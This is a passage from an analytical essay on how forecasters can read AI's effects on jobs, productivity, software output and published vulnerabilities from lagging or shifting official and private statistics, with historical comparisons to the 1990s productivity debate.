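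New laws will change the coverage too. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed SB 951 on 30 September, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). From July 2027, it will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state to publish a quarterly summary. New York legislators have passed a bill that would go beyond a checkbox and make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, but the governor had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). If the official count of AI layoffs rises from zero in late 2027, a forecaster should first suspect that the new forms caused the increase.

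### The payroll survey and its yearly correction

Payroll figures only count jobs, so reading them doesn't require judging employers' motives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey covers almost 120,000 businesses and public bodies (Baker, 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*). It can miss job losses at firms that have closed, which don't respond, and job gains at firms too new to be in the sample. The Bureau estimates these losses and gains, but its estimates can be wrong in the same direction for months.

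Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its monthly jobs survey against tax records. Nearly all American employers have to file reports with their state for unemployment insurance, and these give an almost complete count of jobs. The records arrive late. At the end of August 2026, the monthly survey ran to July, but the published tax-based count ran only to December 2025, according to *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (Berger, 2026). The Bureau compares the two counts for March, publishes a preliminary correction in August or September, and applies the final one the following February.

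| Year to March | Preliminary correction | Final correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due in February 2027 |

The preliminary 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), and the final one from its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The final correction was 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. A third figure, −898,000, is the final correction after adjustment for the usual seasonal pattern of hiring, according to a wire report from the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

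Baker writes that the preliminary and final numbers usually differ little. But the 2024 correction shrank by 220,000 between the two, so the preliminary −79,000 could still become a gain. Even the sign is hard to predict. A day before the release, Berger wrote that the 2026 correction was more likely to be positive than negative.

The Bureau spreads each correction fairly evenly over the twelve months to March, which for 2025 is about 72,000 jobs a month. This is sensible because nobody can date the error, but it means the corrected figures can't show a sudden change that the survey missed. If AI tools had led companies to cut 300,000 jobs in a single month, and the survey had missed the cuts, the corrected series would show a year of slightly weaker growth.

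The correction also affects estimates for months after March. Reuters reported that the February 2026 release lowered estimated job growth for calendar 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Only January to March 2025 fall within the corrected year, and at about 75,000 a month they account for about 225,000 of the 403,000 reduction. Most of the remainder presumably comes from new estimates for the later months.

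Goldman's estimated AI effect of 11,000 jobs a month would be hard to see in these figures. It adds up to 132,000 jobs a year, less than half the average yearly correction. Monthly revisions are also large. When the Bureau reported on 4 December that payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November, it also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

Job figures for a single industry can be too high or too low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), the information sector, which includes software publishers, film studios and telecoms companies, had 87,000 more jobs in March 2026 than the survey had shown, a difference of 3%. This sector is one of the first places an analyst would look for jobs lost to AI, and the monthly figures have understated its employment. The Bureau won't correct them until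 February 2027, so until then forecasters may have to predict the official series even though they know it is probably too low.

The tax records also have gaps. Baker's best explanation for the large corrections of 2024 and 2025 is that employers may have counted workers without legal status in the survey but left them out of their tax filings. The larger-than-average corrections in hotels and restaurants fit this explanation, though Baker admits that a serious test would need more detailed data. If he is right, those jobs existed, and the corrections made the job counts less accurate.

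### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence of an AI effect comes from private payroll data, which have a shorter lag than official statistics. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which pays wages on behalf of employers. The August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. Unlike the government's payroll survey, the data include each worker's age and job title.

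The researchers sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using a published rating of how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up. They compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The drop is concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and is absent where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks.

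The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Separations (dismissals and resignations) fell in both groups, and at least as much in the exposed one. A company that used to hire 100 graduates a year and now hires 80 has no layoffs to report on a WARN notice or announce. New York's zero is therefore compatible with a real effect on young workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) raises the same possibility that AI shows up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment, but for the whole economy.

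The gap depends a lot on what the researchers hold constant. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
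| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The first three rows count against two popular alternative explanations, that higher interest rates hurt these occupations or that remote work moved the jobs elsewhere. But the standard errors in the last two rows are between 5 and 8 points, so with all three factors held constant the gap can't be distinguished from zero.

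Brynjolfsson and his co-authors offer two readings. Employers may have cut back on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect employment through education, because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Holding education constant would then remove part of AI's effect. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which gives the second reading some support, but they don't call it settled, and I wouldn't either.

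Another caution is that the exposed and unexposed groups sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, though by November 2022 their relative position was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level. ADP's clients in the study are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing.

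The study's new headline gap of 19% is not directly comparable with those in earlier versions, which were 13% using data to July 2025 and 16% using data to September 2025. The earlier figures come from a regression that allows for changes at each firm, while the 19% is the simple ratio above. On the simple ratio, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in eleven months, not the six points between 13% and 19%.

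### Household surveys

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studied the whole labour market instead of one age group. It used the government's monthly household survey to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to a summary published by the think tank Brookings. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable jobs should have fallen.

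The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI tools were common. None of its measures of AI exposure or use was related to changes in employment or unemployment. The lab repeats the analysis regularly. Early in 2026 it still described "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level", and an update on 14 October found no clear employment signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

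These results conflict with the ADP study less than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up under 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that group comes to

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1.1%

of all workers at most. A shift of about one worker in a hundred, spread over three and a half years and many occupations, would hardly register in a measure of the whole occupational mix. The household survey also has too few young people in each occupation to track them month by month. Yale's result is good evidence against mass displacement and weak evidence about graduates' first jobs.

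In September, Fairlie and Wu (2026) published a more direct test of AI's effect on young people, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the same household survey to study recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August, when it is usually highest. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces for an effect to show. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

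Unemployment only roughly measures what the ADP study describes, though. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. A Census Bureau working paper from the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), studied graduates by college major and found that those with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu's comparisons would miss the loss of pay, but they should have picked up some of the fall in employment, unless it is confined to a few majors or the graduates left the labour force, for example to study further.

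SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to other studies from the United States and Britain that find weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI since 2022. Several datasets now support the direction of the effect but not its size, which ranges from 5 to 19 points in the ADP study depending on the method. The unemployment rate is probably the wrong series for forecasters to watch for this effect, at least until companies start to dismiss experienced staff.

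### How many firms use AI

AI's effect on jobs should be larger where firms use it, and the Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official measure of that use. In Goldman's December 2026 summary, 25.0% of American establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months.

The series has a break in November 2025. Until then the survey asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau then widened the question to cover AI "in any business function", so a bakery whose owner drafts advertisements with a chatbot now clearly counts. The reported share was roughly 10% in autumn 2025 under the old question and roughly 17% or 18% by the end of the year under the new one, so the change of wording probably added about seven points. Some of that increase may be real growth, but the old series had taken most of a year to rise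 by three or four points.

A chart that doesn't account for the change in the question's wording shows AI use rising from 10% to 25% in a little over a year. About half of that rise comes from the new wording. The rest, seven or eight points since the end of 2025, is still faster growth than any measured with the old question, but the Bureau no longer asks that question, so nobody can say what it would have shown in 2026.

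Firms' own expectations are a modest leading indicator of AI use. Actual use in late 2026 was 25%, 2.3 points above the 22.7% that firms had predicted six months before. They now predict 28.2% for mid-2027, and if they are underestimating by the same amount, the figure will be about 30.5%. This adjustment is based on only one observation, and growth has slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up most American businesses.

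The figure also counts each establishment once, whatever its size or how heavily it uses AI. An establishment that replaces half its customer service staff with AI adds as much to the series as a bakery that uses AI. Over half of establishments with more than 250 staff expect to be using AI in six months, as Lichtenberg reports, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use it.

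### Productivity

If AI lets people do more in each hour, the effect should eventually appear in productivity statistics. Productivity growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours worked, so an error in either one carries into the result. Suppose output grows by 2.7% in a year and hours by 1.0%, which gives productivity growth of 1.7%. If tax records later show that hours grew by only 0.4%, the estimate rises by about a third, to 2.3%, with no change in how people worked.

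The 0.6-point cut in this example is about the size of the real correction for the year to March 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes hours mostly from the payroll survey and output mainly from spending and sales data, which a payroll correction largely leaves unchanged. Baker notes that the large corrections of 2024 and 2025 therefore implied somewhat higher productivity growth. He calls the effect of the 2026 correction "a rounding error", and it is small, but slightly larger than the headline correction suggests. The usual productivity figure covers private business, where the correction was −178,000 jobs, a bigger cut than the total because government jobs were revised up. This would add about 0.1 points to productivity growth.

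If Baker's explanation for the earlier corrections is right, the missing workers were immigrants whom employers left out of their tax filings. These workers would still have helped produce the output, so removing them from the count would make everyone else look more productive. Some of the recent improvement in American productivity may therefore come from undercounting workers, and no official series separates out that part.

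Quarterly figures change even more. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of −0.8%, then revised it to −1.5% a month later and to −1.8% by September. Growth then exceeded 4% in both the second and third quarters. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point a year would be too small to detect in any single quarter.

Economists disagree about what these numbers mean. In February 2026, soon after the payroll correction, Erik Brynjolfsson of the ADP study argued in the *Financial Times* that productivity growth in 2025 had been nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%, and that the gains from AI were becoming visible. Output had held up while job growth had almost vanished. This could mean that the economy needed fewer workers, but it could also mean that companies had become cautious about hiring and were working their existing staff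 harder, which often raises output per hour for a while.

The main objection to attributing productivity growth to AI is timing. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in December 2025 that productivity had been growing at about 2% a year for five or six years, and that this growth had started before AI could explain it. He suggested that companies had automated during the pandemic, when workers were scarce. Adoption figures partly support him. If only about a tenth of firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, those firms would have needed very large gains to lift the national average by a full percentage point. This argument is weaker because large firms use AI more and produce most of the output, but it still applies.

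The disagreement matters to the Federal Reserve because faster productivity growth lets the economy expand with less inflation. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated in January 2026 to succeed Powell, had argued that AI would hold prices down and leave room for lower interest rates, much as Alan Greenspan had argued about computers in the 1990s. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in February that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason to cut rates, since spending on data centres raises demand before any productivity gains arrive. Goldman estimates that American investment in AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP.

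Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official productivity figures should look worse at first even if AI works. A new general-purpose technology needs a lot of preparation, such as retraining staff, reorganising work and cleaning up data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this preparation but mostly don't count its results as output.

Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year.

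- In year 1, five of them spend all their time preparing the company for AI, and the other 95 produce 95 units. Measured productivity falls by 5%.
- In year 2 the preparation is finished, and all 100 people produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 13.7%, from 95 to 108.

The real improvement over the two years is 8%. The official series understates productivity growth while companies are investing and overstates it when the investment pays off, which produces the J shape. The dip appears only while this hidden investment grows faster than output. If five people in every hundred did this hidden investment work every year, the official level of productivity would be too low but its growth rate would be right. For computer hardware and software together, the three economists estimated that productivity relative to both labour and capital was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official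 figures showed.

The J-curve argument is weak as a forecasting tool because it fits almost any number. Weak productivity growth can be read as a sign that companies are still investing, and strong growth as a sign that they have begun to benefit. To distinguish the J-curve from a technology that isn't worth the investment, an analyst would need a record of the hidden investment itself, such as the hours staff spend on retraining and reorganisation, and no official survey collects those hours regularly.

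## Earlier signals: tests, usage data and intake queues

Before an AI model can raise the count of published flaws, it has to be able to find them, people have to use it for that, and they have to report what it finds. Each step leaves records, which often appear months before the official count changes. Tests of what models can do usually come first, then data on use and spending, then queues of reports waiting for review. Counts of finished products, such as new phone apps, appear at about the same time as CVE records but earlier than productivity figures. Earlier signals are usually less reliable, because more can happen before the official record changes.

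### Tests of what models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. In one, The Last Ones, taking over a company's systems requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

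In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has hardened systems and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network without help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

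The monthly number of published CVE records tripled between April and November. The lead time depends on which dates the forecaster compares:

- From the April result to August, when the monthly count first passed twice its April level, is four months.
- From the April result to June, when serious flaws at the large organisations that Epoch AI tracks reached three times their old record, is two months.
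- AISI also sets hacking exercises, and no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Counting from then to June 2026 gives 14 months.
- Poleg found serious flaws already rising in February 2026, two months before the April result. On that reading the test gave no warning at all.

A lead of about three months would fit the usual 90-day embargo. But vendors were also examining their own products more closely that spring, and GitHub was cataloguing old flaws, and either could have produced the same timing. To separate these causes, a forecaster would need several jumps in test results, including some that were not followed by a surge in published flaws.

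December's result may become a second case, but its starting date is unclear because early signals have reporting lags too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and AISI's report came at least two months later. A forecaster who expects a three-month lead and counts from 1 December would look for a new surge around March 2027. If the forecaster counted from September, they would have looked for it by December, just after growth had nearly stopped.

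Tests also have ceilings. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported in the spring that the newest models scored too high on AISI's tests for the tests to measure further progress. The security company Irregular had a similar problem in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A forecaster watching only that score would have seen a small improvement, even though GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra always did.

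The best-known measure of progress on software tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit, which estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, calculate that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The latest estimate, for a model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours, but METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours and no longer actively updates the series.

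Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that models could carry out an attack like July's break-in at Hugging Face. The tests were a poorer guide to ordinary crime. Newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026. Tests on simulated networks measure what a model can do when someone directs it at a target and no one is defending it, so they are little help in predicting how many criminals will try.

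Criminals may also have to wait for models they can run without restrictions. AISI found that in 2025 open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by six to ten months on cyber tests, and that the gap has since narrowed. If that pattern holds, open models with the abilities Mythos Preview had in April should appear between October 2026 and February 2027, or sooner. AISI warns that its finding doesn't show whether open models will make a similarly large jump.

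### Usage, spending and job adverts

AI companies know the most about how people use AI, and they choose what to publish. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of Claude conversations. In September 2025 it reported that the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. This was useful early information because the payroll research on young workers found that employment fell most in jobs where people mostly use AI this way. But Anthropic sells the product and uses its own model to classify the conversations, and the index leaves out use of competitors' products. It also can't show what people did with the answers.

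*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines internal usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the coding assistant Copilot, with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. Anyone who assumed that releases would grow as fast as commits would have forecast far too many.

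The researchers explain the gap by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage of coding, one of review and equal weights, gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

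The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If AI raises code to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26%.

AI use also leaves public traces. In September 2026 Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits on GitHub that credited an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. That share probably reflects default settings more than market share, since Claude Code adds a credit line unless the user turns it off. If Anthropic changed the default, the count could suddenly collapse even if people kept writing code the same way.

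Spending data have similar gaps. Ramp, a corporate card company, reported in autumn 2025 that more than 40% of its American business customers were paying for AI. The Census Bureau's survey, which then used an older and narrower question, put AI use at roughly 10% of firms. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, and it has an interest in being known as a source of business data. Its figure also leaves out free tools and subscriptions that employees buy themselves, so it probably understates AI use among Ramp's customers.

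Official spending figures don't yet show companies building software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues report that the software American firms build themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure wouldn't rise if the same staff built twice as much. In a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with AI agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and the question didn't measure how much money was involved.

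Job adverts should change before payrolls do, because companies advertise jobs before filling them, so they could have given an early sign of the fall in hiring of young people. But on the job site Indeed, adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and had already dropped well below that peak when ChatGPT came out that November. A forecaster who took the drop as the start of AI's effect would have dated the effect before ChatGPT existed. Malo and colleagues note that adverts respond to general hiring conditions as well as AI. Job sites also can't count the jobs that companies fill without advertising.

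### Queues of incoming reports

Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose more than fivefold from January to May 2026. Published CVEs rose by only 60% over the same period, but by October they were four times January's level. The surge in reports therefore seems to have come several months before the surge in published CVEs. People outside GitHub could not have used most of that lead, because the company released the figures only after the rise in reports.

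Intake can also rise without any rise in real flaws. In 2025 the curl project, which then paid a bounty for valid reports, received a flood of reports that AI tools had made up. Project lead Daniel Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that fewer than 5% of the 2025 reports were real, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Using the old rate would have overestimated the number of real flaws by a factor of about three. Stenberg then closed the bounty programme to stop people from sending junk for money, which changed what the queue measured.

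Apple's App Store is a different kind of queue, because Apple reviews every submission before users can download it. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, reported Apple's statement in June that developers were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour. Apple reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024, or about 880 an hour. Most submissions are updates to existing apps, so the total may have risen by little more than 14% even though new apps were doubling at the time.

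Waiting times may be a better sign of strain. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), small and mid-sized game studios said approvals that usually took 24 to 48 hours were in some cases taking several weeks. The studios were anonymous and chose to complain, so they may have had worse delays than most. If the delays are widespread, though, counts of new apps will understate demand.

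### How a cap changed the arXiv count

Researchers often post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, long before a journal publishes them, so submissions there are an early signal of what will appear in the scientific literature. Monthly submissions reached 40,363 in September 2026, about double the level two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

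The rise doesn't prove that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only 1%. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month, so October was a little below the trend. One month is too little data to tell whether the cap caused the shortfall.

The cap has also changed what the series measures. Suppose that in an ordinary month 30,000 people submit one paper each, 3,000 submit two and 800 submit five, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two removes 2,400 papers, leaving 37,600. If the next month's count is 42,000, the number of papers people wanted to submit has risen by about 12%. But if the 800 busiest submitters passed their extra papers to co-authors, the cap removed nothing and the rise was 5%. Only arXiv could check this, by comparing who submitted papers before and after the cap.

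The September count may be inflated if researchers who heard about the cap in advance hurried to submit. From October, researchers may be holding back some of the papers above the limit, and nobody counts that backlog.

### The missing flood of new apps

In September 2025 the software developer Mike Judge asked in *Where's the Shovelware?* why AI coding tools had not produced a flood of low-quality, hastily made software. He charted new apps, games and other software projects, found the numbers "flat at best", and concluded that nobody was shipping more than before. His doubts began with a METR trial in which experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

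Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected within days that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools had become good. Later figures support Searls. The App Store numbers below are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported by The Information and Sellers (2026) in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*. The Steam total comes from Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026). The domain figures come from Verisign's *Q3 2025 Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* and *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026).

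| Series | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New App Store apps | Down 48% from 2016 to 2024 | Up 30% in 2025, then doubled in the first half of 2026 to about 560,000 |
| New games on Steam, the main PC games store | About 21,200 in 2025 | 30,527 by 5 December 2026 |
| Registered domain names | Up 4.5% in the year to September 2025 | Up 8.1% in the year to June 2026 |

New App Store releases had probably started to rise while Judge was writing. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 128,000 new apps in the first quarter of 2025, compared with an average of about 115,000 a quarter in 2024. A rise of that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers a decade. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) made the rise clear three months after Judge's article. Published on 5 December, it reported 557,000 new apps for the year so far. At the same daily rate, the full-year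 total would have been about 600,000, close to Sensor Tower's figure of nearly 600,000.

Other counts rose later. Santo, who had found Judge's question compelling, reported in *The shovelware cometh* (February 2026) that posts presenting new projects on the forum Hacker News had more than doubled in a year. Steam's sharpest rise came in the autumn, from 2,887 new games in September to 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). Developers disclosed using generative AI in 53% of November's games. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* attributes 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly releases to games that use AI.

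Judge's claim about output therefore lasted only months, but a narrower doubt, about whether people use the extra apps, has held up better. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that downloads rose by just 2% while the number of new apps doubled. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people just haven't found them yet.

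*So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), from the research lab Answer.AI, found that the median number of releases a year among the 1,500 most downloaded packages for the programming language Python stayed at around five or six from 2018 to 2025. This is decent evidence about established projects up to 2025, but it leaves out new ones, where AI's effect has been largest. For forecasting productivity, how much people use apps matters more than how many apps exist, since unused apps don't save time.

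### How to test an indicator

A fair test of an indicator uses the data as it stood at the time. A back-test on today's figures would credit the App Store count with a warning in early 2025, but much of Judge's data ended that spring and Appfigures announced the rise only in December. Likewise, a back-test should include GitHub's weekly report counts only from the day GitHub published them, and AISI's result on Zero Energy only from 1 December. Some indicators lose most of their lead under this rule.

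The next step is to count false alarms as well as hits. Suppose an indicator has existed for 40 quarters, and the official series surged in four of them.

| | Surge followed | No surge followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator rose | 3 | 9 |
| Indicator did not rise | 1 | 27 |

The signal rose before three of the four surges (75%), but only three of its 12 rises (25%) came before a surge. A rise is still a useful warning, because surges happen in only 10% of all quarters. Writers on AI usually remember the rises that came before something important, and few people keep a list of the others.

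Searching through many candidates makes matters worse, as it did for Google Flu Trends. An indicator that rises at random in half of all quarters has a one in eight chance of rising before each of three surges. Among 20 such indicators, two or three would rise before all three surges by luck. The test is fairer if the forecaster writes down in advance what would count against the indicator. Malo and colleagues do this for each step from what AI agents can do to what companies buy. For example, unchanged software spending and use of commercial products would count against the claim that companies are switching to tools they build themselves. They also moved their assumed arrival date for coding agents by up to six months either way. The acceleration in new software packages remained, but the best-fitting date differed across package registries.

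An indicator also has to improve on the official series alone. By July 2026, anyone could have extended the growth in published CVEs from April to June and come close to the year's likely total. Adding a capability test to that forecast would have helped only if it reduced the error or gave the same answer sooner. A test could have given the answer sooner, in April, but nobody had a previous case from which to estimate how many extra flaws a success on The Last Ones implied.

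Finally, people change their behavior in response to measures. AI developers have a reason to train for tests whose results they know will be public, and arXiv, GitHub and curl changed their rules when their queues grew too long. Steam's count of games that disclose AI may be affected next. Valve, which runs Steam, asks developers to declare AI-generated content that players will see or hear, but not their use of AI coding tools. If players start to avoid games with the label, developers will have a reason to declare less, and the share of games that disclose AI could fall while AI use keeps rising.

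## Past cases: official figures and new technologies

Officials also had to judge the effects of personal computers, the internet, e-cigarettes and driver assistance from poor figures, which were usually old or covered less than they seemed to. But when many people feared mass automation after 2013, ordinary employment statistics were a better guide than the forecasts.

### Computers and productivity

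In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973. From 1979 to 1997, while businesses were buying huge numbers of computers, it grew only 1.2% a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

The figures could have been right. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews the usual explanations for the paradox, including that computers made up only a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. If computers earn 1% of national income and their stock grows by 25% a year, standard growth accounting multiplies the two, so computers add only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

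Economists at the Federal Reserve suspected that the figures were also too low. Slifman and Corrado, in *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, noted that official productivity had grown by about 1.25% a year since 1973 for all private business, but by 1.75% for nonfinancial corporations, which produced about two-thirds of the output. That leaves very little for everyone else:

(1.25 − ⅔ × 1.75) / ⅓ = 0.25% a year

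If the official figures were right, partnerships, family firms and other businesses outside that group barely improved their productivity in two decades, and hotel workers became 1.5% less productive every year.

The likely cause was mismeasured prices. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing revenue by a price index. If hotel bills rise by 5% and two percentage points of that pay for better rooms, statisticians who count the whole 5% as inflation will record no growth in output. In 2000 the Minneapolis Fed's *Improving Our Understanding of Productivity* called years of zero growth outside the corporate sector "not credible" and attributed them mostly to price measurement.

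Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan used a similar suspicion to argue against raising interest rates in 1996. Unemployment was a little over 5%, low enough that many economists expected inflation to pick up. But companies were paying higher wages without raising prices much, and their profits were holding up. In an economy where wages are the only cost, if hourly pay rises by 3.5%, prices rise by 2% and profit margins stay the same, output per hour must have risen by about 1.5%. Official figures at the time showed output per hour growing by an average of only 0.89% a year from 1989 to 1995.

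On 24 September 1996 the Fed's rate-setting committee left its main rate at 5.25%, with one vote against. It raised the rate by a quarter of a point in March 1997 and held it there until it cut rates in autumn 1998. Consumer prices rose by about 2% a year from 1997 to 1999, even as unemployment fell towards 4%.

The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares estimates of productivity growth published at three different times. Average growth for 1989 to 1995 was estimated at 0.89% in September 1996, 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026. Most of the upward revision came by early 2000, after statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999.

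The software change reclassified the software that businesses buy from an ingredient, like flour in bread, to an investment, like an oven. Suppose a country produces bread worth 1,000, and its bakeries buy software worth 10 from a local firm. GDP is 1,000 under the old rules and 1,010 under the new ones. If bread then grows to 1,020 and software to 12, with the same hours worked, productivity growth is 2.0% under the old rules and 2.2% under the new ones. The 1996 figure was too low by the standards of 2000, but part of the upward revision came from this change in coverage, which nobody had adopted in 1996.

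Greenspan was right that official growth figures were too low. They were off by 0.62 points, about two-fifths of today's estimate. He was also right that productivity was about to grow much faster, and it grew by more than 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000. But most of that growth came after the September 1996 meeting. Even in today's data, growth was slow from 1989 to 1995, so evidence that the old figures were too low did not show that a boom had begun.

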